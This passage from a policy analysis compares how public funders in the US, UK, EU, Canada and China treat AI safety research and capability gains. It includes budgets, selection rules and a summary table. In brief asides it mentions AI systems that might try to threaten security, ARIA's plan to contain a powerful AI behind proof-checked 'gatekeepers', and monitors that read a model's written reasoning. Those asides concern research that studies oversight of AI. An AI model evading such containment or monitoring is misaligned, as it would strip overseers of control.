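These comparisons are rough. NSF's annual figure is undated, so it may not describe 2023 exactly. The 1.6% covers one programme, not all of NSF's safety spending, and some of the money may have come from the two philanthropies. NSF also has a private partner for the laboratories, the Astera Institute.

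A laboratory also needs robots and instruments, while a grant for safety theory mostly pays for people. If $20 million buys one laboratory with ten researchers, or 20 safety projects with three researchers each, the safety projects employ six times as many people. Dollar totals are therefore a poor measure of how many people work on each aim, though they do show which aim NSF has recently chosen for its largest announcements.

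### Whether the grants pay for work that companies would not

A public grant adds most when it pays for something that nobody else would have done. For a project that costs a given amount, a simple estimate is

Research added = grant × (1 − share that companies would have funded anyway)

If companies would have funded 60% of a $1.5 million project, the grant adds $600,000 of research. The other $900,000 frees company money for other uses, including capabilities.

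DARPA argues that companies neglect the AI Forge problems because they offer no immediate commercial payoff. Companies may have too little reason to fund this research even if it would help them sell more systems, as the adoption hypothesis suggests, because their rivals could also benefit. If one company pays for a trusted test that all its rivals can use, it bears the whole cost but gains only part of the extra sales. AI Forge requires teams to share their results, preferably under permissive open-source licences, which suits research of this kind.

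The claim of neglect is still doubtful for some of these subjects. Interpretability and control are established research areas at the leading AI companies. If 6% of Anthropic's spending on research, training and internal computing went to safety in the first half of 2026, that came to roughly $356 million, excluding salaries. This is about 18 times the whole budget planned for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The estimate applies one week's share to the whole half-year, so it could be well off, but even a tenth of it would exceed the NSF programme's planned budget.

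Companies have less reason to pay for the safety of systems they don't sell. So NSF's projects on power grids and home robots, and the VERITAS work on university computing, seem likely to have added research that companies would not have funded.

A DARPA programme called CLARA could also advance safety and capability together in the same design. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that it will combine the flexibility of machine learning with the provable conclusions of automated reasoning. DARPA thinks the industry's current approach of attaching reasoning tools to a language model provides weak assurance. A company that has spent billions on language models has little incentive to fund an alternative.

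Research that overlaps with company work can still be useful, because academics can publish unflattering results about a commercial model and check a company's claims about its own safeguards. They need access to good models for this. Ellen Zegura, who leads NSF's computing directorate, has said that the agency may not be able to afford the most advanced AI but can support access to models one tier below. That would be enough for much of the published safety research, which has rarely needed a frontier model. AI Forge aims to provide access to frontier models as well.

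But this access gives companies a lot of influence over the programme. They helped choose the research problems and will have a place in the forum. DARPA tells them that AI Forge lets them use the brainpower of top universities and help shape how the next generation of AI systems is verified. A company could reasonably steer the programme towards work it already wanted done. To detect this, DARPA could ask companies before each cycle which problems they plan to fund themselves, although the companies would have an incentive to understate their plans.

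### Too little money, or a brake on progress

Advocates can easily argue for more safety spending on the basis of proportions. The one-third share that Bengio and colleagues called for would be over $230 million of NSF's $700 million a year, more than 20 times the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Jones's estimate for the whole country, at least 1% of GDP, would be hundreds of billions of dollars.

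But a much larger budget would help only if there were enough good projects to fund. One of NSF's aims in 2023 was to create a community of researchers in the subject, which suggests that it thought the existing one was too small, if there was one at all. The number of strong proposals NSF had to turn down would be a better guide than a target of one third to how much more it could usefully have spent.

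The Trump administration, by contrast, has described safety policy as an obstacle. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) calls the Biden administration's AI policies "overreaching and harmful" and says the Action Plan sought to remove onerous regulations. This objection to rules does not apply in the same way to research grants, which don't force any company to wait. Grants do use money and researchers that could have gone to other work, but moving $10 million a year from safety to capabilities would add only about 1.4% to a $700 million budget.

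The administration's support for AI Forge is therefore consistent with its dislike of regulation. Officials can believe both that mandatory tests slow companies down and that better tests would help companies sell their products. Safety does slow adoption, however, when a system fails a test. Research can make the test quicker and more accurate, but somebody still has to decide whether to use the system.

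Some people who care most about safety also welcome AI Forge. The online post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* introduces a letter from the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, and calls the work a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. But one worry is that armed forces will use reliable AI for far more dangerous jobs. If research halves the rate of serious failures but armed forces use the systems three times as often, failures rise by half. Neither NSF nor DARPA can settle this through grants, because the outcome depends on how commanders use what the researchers build.

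NSF may soon be better able to test its own selection rules. Its October 2026 announcement included a new Office of Metascience, which will study how researchers respond to different methods of review and funding, and will publish its experiments. The office could ask a random half of applicants for safety grants to estimate how much their work would improve general capabilities, and give those estimates to reviewers. If the estimates changed which projects reviewers chose, NSF would learn that its existing rules had been letting through capability gains that reviewers cared about. If not, it could drop the question and spare applicants the paperwork.

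## How funders outside the United States describe the two aims

British ministers say that safety research will help people adopt AI and make Britain more competitive, but the country's funding bodies have very different rules for applying this idea. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, funds alignment research and accepts any capability gains that come with it. The research councils mainly seek new capabilities and attach conditions about responsible conduct. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) planned to develop new capabilities inside a secure facility, but dropped the plan because AI companies were advancing faster than it had expected.

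### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and philanthropies. In its press release, the UK government claimed that solving alignment would maintain Britain's competitive edge and remove the lack of trust that it called "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". It also hoped the project would help safety keep pace with capabilities. These aims can conflict, because wider adoption gives companies that sell AI more money to spend on making it more capable.

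AISI's *Our priority research areas* limits the Alignment Project to two questions: how to prevent AI systems from doing things that threaten collective security, even if they try, and how to design systems that don't try. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, reviewers judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver the work.

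None of these criteria concerns capability gains. A proposal that would only make a model more accurate would probably fail on relevance, so AISI may exclude much of the work NSF ruled out in 2023, when it excluded safety gains that merely follow from better performance. But the criteria don't rule out a proposal that answers one of AISI's questions and also makes models much more capable. Companies can apply, and the project offers to connect grantees with private investors, which gives some grantees a reason to prefer safety methods they can also sell. AISI's *How to apply* also lists furthering the deployment of safe systems among the outputs that count in a proposal's favour.

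AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with the £27 million available, an average of about £450,000 each. At that average, funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals would have cost about £18 million more. This is a rough upper limit on how much more money could have been well spent on the shortlist, since reviewers presumably rejected some of the 41 because they were weak.

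The funded projects differ in how they treat capability:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The team trains the checker to act as little as possible on its own initiative, so it deliberately gives up an ability that most developers are trying to increase.
- Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere want to build a framework for balancing capability and safety. AISI is therefore paying for research on a trade-off that the government's press release doesn't mention.
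- Physicists at Stanford are studying an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. They want to make the result of training easier to predict, and so easier to steer towards safe behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance.

The Stanford project is the clearest case of AISI accepting a capability gain. If the change let a developer reach the same quality with 20% less computing, the same chips could do 25% more training. AISI presents this test as part of the project's value and doesn't discuss it as a risk. The gain may well be worth having if the optimiser makes models easier to steer, but the published criteria gave reviewers no particular reason to weigh the capability gain against the improvement in steering.

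AI companies also help fund the project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are members of the coalition. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria. This arrangement brings in money that taxpayers would otherwise have to provide, but it also lets companies favour research that suits their products.

The project's future is uncertain. When AISI announced the grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer. By August 2026, AISI said on its web page *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants. One existing scheme, described in AISI's *Grants*, offers universities and non-profits up to £200,000 per project for research that would not otherwise happen.

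The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British government promised AISI another £120 million in October 2026. The government argued that Britain will benefit economically from AI only if its infrastructure, services and businesses can withstand AI-enabled threats. The £120 million is not comparable with the £27 million for the Alignment Project, because AISI spends much of its budget on its own testing of models.

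### Safeguarded AI

ARIA funds research that it thinks is unlikely to succeed without its help. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan, from early 2024, was to keep a powerful AI in a secure facility and use it to make narrower products, such as a controller for an electricity grid. Each product would come with a mathematical guarantee of safety for its intended use. ARIA hoped this would help build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only through such "gatekeepers".

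The guarantees come from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a written specification. A proof covers every possible input, instead of only the ones a test tries. A small program that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take almost 600 years. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is much easier and doesn't require trusting whoever wrote it, so people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust. The weak point is the specification. A firewall proven to block every attack on a list may still let in one that nobody listed.

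The plan needed new AI capabilities, and in June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million to a single organisation to develop them. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), sought capabilities more openly than anything in the Alignment Project but also took more precautions. Companies and universities could not host the work directly, because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. The host had to be a British non-profit with strong cybersecurity and a board whose only task was to ensure that decisions about the technology served humanity. ARIA also asked applicants how they would avoid "undue incentives to race ahead at the expense of safety". Public funders rarely admit so directly that their own project could make a race worse.

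Applicants also had to forecast how far their work would improve on off-the-shelf tools, allowing for general progress in AI over the same two years. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then running the programme, explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities ARIA wanted would soon arrive anyway, so ARIA stopped the selection and ended the project.

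ARIA moved the money to tools for writing, storing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Dalrymple's successor Nora Ammann gives a second reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA had also hoped that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but concluded that events had proved this wrong.

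Capability progress therefore helped one part of the programme and made another unworkable. Better models will probably be better at finding proofs, and ARIA no longer has to pay for that ability. But the gatekeeper plan could limit the risks of powerful AI only if developers adopted it before they released such systems widely, and they released them without it. ARIA kept the part of the programme that makes AI easier to use in critical systems and dropped the part that would have restricted its deployment. This was probably the best use of the money given what developers were doing, but it is a poor example of safety and capability advancing together.

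The new tools will be open source, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to use them to train models that reason better. He calls this a "win-win", because models that are better at proofs will make the tools more valuable. A proof checker is also harder to cheat than an ordinary software test, since the model has to be right in every case. This is a good argument about software, but a model that is better at formal reasoning may also be better at finding security flaws or at capability research, and an open licence does not prevent those uses.

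Ammann describes the relation between safety and progress more carefully. She argues that when society can't check what AI produces, it suffers security incidents that it fails to prevent and misses out on useful applications that it doesn't dare to adopt. She also says it is an open question how far alignment methods will keep working as capabilities advance.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has changed its rules for applicants accordingly, going from excluding companies to inviting them within 18 months. In December 2026, its call for cybersecurity projects was open to companies as well as universities and non-profits. Teams must use AI to build software components with machine-checked proofs of their main security properties, and a separate team then attacks the results. In the previous round, ARIA also judged applicants on whether they could bring their work into large-scale use. The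 programme runs until the end of 2027, so its main results are still to come.

### The UK research councils

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the country's seven research councils, spends far more on AI than either AISI's grant schemes or ARIA's programme. UKRI's AI strategy describes a future in which Britain uses AI to drive growth and improve lives. In it, UKRI also accepts a duty to ensure that AI is deployed safely, and lists alignment and malicious use among the issues to consider. Responsible and trustworthy AI is one of its six priorities, along with areas such as skills, infrastructure and adoption. UKRI has committed £1.6 billion to the AI sector over four years, its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030, but the strategy doesn't divide the money between the six priorities, so outsiders can't tell how much will pay for safety.

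The first major investment under the strategy was in capabilities. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, a call from its engineering and physical sciences council, offered up to £40 million for novel AI research that would "secure the UK's stake in the next generation of AI systems". Applicants could choose their own subject, as long as it did not duplicate what the frontier companies emphasise. The call covered safety under a general condition about responsible innovation. The laboratory had to employ someone to work on equality and diversity, but had to consider bias, privacy, security and ethics only "where appropriate".

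The rule against duplication is similar to AISI's condition that research would not otherwise occur, but applies to capability research. It makes sense for a funder with far less money than the companies. It also has a drawback for safety, because much current safety research depends on features of today's models, such as written reasoning that a monitor can read. If a laboratory finds a very different way to build AI, some of that research may no longer apply. But a new design could also be easier to understand, and UKRI lists explainable AI among its aims. The call let applicants decide whether to look for such a design.

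According to the UK government, Raia Hadsell, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, chaired the review panel. She is well placed to know which ideas the companies are already pursuing, but her employer has an interest in what publicly funded rivals work on.

In June 2026 UKRI chose two laboratories instead of one and raised the total to up to £60 million, more than twice the budget of the Alignment Project. Each laboratory received about £8 million at first, with the rest dependent on a review in autumn 2026. One, led by University College London, will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. The other, led by Oxford, will look for ways to train AI without vast centralised computing power. UKRI presented both as a way to "stay ahead in global race". David Barber, who leads the University College London laboratory, also wants to reduce inaccurate answers, and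 Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford one, wants AI that is better aligned with human needs. These aims mostly address harms from incompetence, which better capabilities are most likely to reduce. But if the projects make advanced AI cheap to run, dangerous uses will also become cheaper.

UKRI's innovation agency, Innovate UK, also seeks to advance AI capabilities directly. The Henry Royce Institute's *New Innovate UK opportunities to build the UK’s next wave of Frontier AI* describes a £2.5 million call for small feasibility studies, at least a quarter of which must concern foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most current AI products.

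### The Singapore Consensus

Countries that fund AI partly to beat each other may hesitate to share what they learn about safety. Despite this rivalry, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on research priorities. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and leading Chinese institutions, all in a personal capacity. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting research agenda for funders and scientists, which has no funding attached.

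Their case for more safety research starts with the usual argument that the two aims are complements. People need confidence in AI before they will embrace it, and that confidence also leaves more room for innovation by avoiding a public backlash. Their second step is to concede that safety is falling behind and argue that investment in safety research has to accelerate to keep pace. Researchers don't yet know how to deal with all the risks, while commercial competition keeps making systems more capable. Song and colleagues limit their agenda to research that makes AI more trustworthy and not "merely more powerful", but like AISI, they do not propose a way to measure how much more powerful a safety project might make it.

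They also identify "areas of mutual interest", meaning research and information that developers would want to share widely out of self-interest. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but cooperate on safety information and standards. They argue that some safety advances give rivals little competitive edge, while an AI accident or a successful misuse would hurt everyone. Their suggested areas include certain verification mechanisms, risk evaluations and standards for managing risk.

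Leaving aside any wish to help, a developer benefits from sharing a safety advance if

(fall in the chance of a rival's accident) × (what that accident would cost the developer) > business lost to the rival

Song and colleagues' first example is a risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer must take a specific action. A threshold might require a developer to add safeguards before releasing a model that can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. Suppose that a rival's accident would cost a developer £2 billion in lost customers and new restrictions, and that sharing a well-designed threshold makes the accident half a percentage point less likely. Sharing is then worth £10 million to the developer. The developer would lose little business by sharing, because knowing when to stop does not help a rival build a better model.

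A developer that obeys the threshold by delaying a release while its rivals carry on can lose far more than it would by publishing a document. Anthropic changed its policy on pausing partly for this reason. Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of an unsafe type, whichever airline owns it. Without regulators who have a similar power over AI, the claim about mutual interest is convincing for writing thresholds together but much less so for keeping to them.

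Formal verification, one form of the verification research that the agenda also covers, offers a larger competitive edge. A model that can prove its own code correct produces more dependable software, and customers will pay for that. Suppose a developer finds a better way to train such models, and sharing it would cost £50 million in lost contracts. With the same £2 billion at stake, sharing would be worthwhile only if it made a rival's accident at least 2.5 percentage points less likely. The developer would probably keep the method secret. This is consistent with Song and colleagues, who claim a mutual interest only in certain kinds of verification, but it means that the label "safety" does not predict which research companies will share.

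ARIA pays for verification tools itself and gives them to everyone, so that no company gains an edge from owning them. This solves the problem of secrecy but not the problem of capability spillovers. If one developer's model scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival's scores 90, a free tool that adds 5 points to both leaves the gap unchanged but raises the top score to 105. A safety advance can therefore make the most dangerous systems more powerful even if it has no effect on competition.

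### The European Union and Canada

The European Commission called its 2020 white paper on AI "a European approach to excellence and trust", and it has presented the two together ever since. It says it spends about €1 billion a year on AI through its research and digital programmes.

The main rule is in the standard application form for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Applicants who plan to develop or use AI must show that their system will be technically robust, which includes coping with failures and errors in proportion to the risk. This condition applies to all AI projects, so it covers far more research than a dedicated safety programme would. It does not exclude work that advances capabilities, so a project to build a more powerful language model can qualify if the applicants explain how they will make it robust. The condition may still matter a good deal,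 because the EU's AI Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing. Part of the institute's research budget goes through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which is contributing up to C$1 million to the Alignment Project on the institute's behalf. That money is reserved for Canadian research but otherwise follows the criteria of Britain's AISI, so Canada accepts capability gains on the same terms as Britain.

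### China and the translation of "safety"

China's official formula is to coordinate development and security, and its 2023 rules on generative AI similarly give the two equal weight. The need to coordinate them implies that they can conflict, but the formula does not specify which should take priority.

The Chinese word in the formula, *anquan*, means both safety and security, and can cover accidental failures, hacking and threats to political stability. The 2023 rules, for example, require generative AI providers to uphold "core socialist values". A Chinese budget for AI *anquan* could therefore pay for research on hidden goals, protection against cyberattacks or filters that block politically sensitive answers. Only the first clearly counts as AI safety in English usage, so comparing spending totals would mean little even if China published its own.

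Chinese public funders support research that would count as safety research anywhere. The National Natural Science Foundation of China has a major programme on explainable and generalisable AI. Explainable systems are easier to oversee and generalisable ones can do more, so the programme aims at both safety and capability. In late 2023 the foundation also listed the alignment of large models as a topic in a funding call on generative AI. In 2025 the leading Chinese institutions in the field formed a network that represents them abroad. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development before safety.

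Like Chinese, German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, and the French name of Canada's AI Safety Institute translates "safety" as *sécurité*. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to signal more emphasis on crime and national security. A Chinese translator could reasonably use the same name for both. NSF's 2023 rule, under which it funded work on safety but not on protection against attackers, would need explaining in Chinese.

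Song and colleagues define safe AI as trustworthy, reliable and secure. This definition makes it easier for people from different countries to agree on a text. It also allows somebody worried about hackers and somebody worried about losing control of AI to both support more "safety" research and then fund entirely different projects.

### Which funders acknowledge a cost

The UK government comes closest to denying that safety involves a trade-off, because it presents alignment as good for both adoption and competitiveness and doesn't mention anything Britain gives up. Dalrymple's "win-win" is a narrower claim of the same kind. The European Commission also presents its two aims as mutually supportive. UKRI accepts a duty to make AI safe but doesn't consider whether this could slow the growth it wants. Canada chose between computing and safety in its budget but did not describe the choice as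 a trade-off.

ARIA acknowledged a conflict between capabilities and safety most clearly, in a 2025 call that it later cancelled. AISI funds research on trade-offs between the two, and China's formula implies that such trade-offs exist. Song and colleagues acknowledge that competition is driving capabilities ahead of safety, but they concentrate on research where cooperation requires little sacrifice. None of the British calls requires applicants to estimate how much their safety research would improve general capabilities.

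| Funder or agenda | Stated relation | Selection rule | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, Alignment Project | Alignment builds trust and speeds up adoption | Must address risks from misaligned systems; accepts capability gains | £27 million, including partners' money |
| ARIA, 2025 call (cancelled) | New capabilities are useful if contained | Secure British non-profit only; sought capabilities | £18 million |
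| ARIA, Safeguarded AI since 2026 | Verification prevents incidents and allows adoption | Machine-checked proofs of security; accepts capability gains | £59 million for the whole programme |
| UKRI, two AI laboratories | Britain must lead, and has a duty to deploy AI safely | Must not duplicate frontier companies; seeks capabilities | Up to £60 million, within a £1.6 billion AI budget |
| Singapore Consensus | Safety research must keep pace with commercial growth | More trustworthy AI, not merely more powerful AI | None |
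| European Union | Excellence and trust belong together | AI must be technically robust; accepts capability gains | About €1 billion a year for all AI |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute | Safety supports responsible development | For its Alignment Project money, Canadian research under AISI's criteria | C$50 million over five years |
| China | Development and security need coordination | Varies by call; one major programme seeks both aims | No published total for safety |
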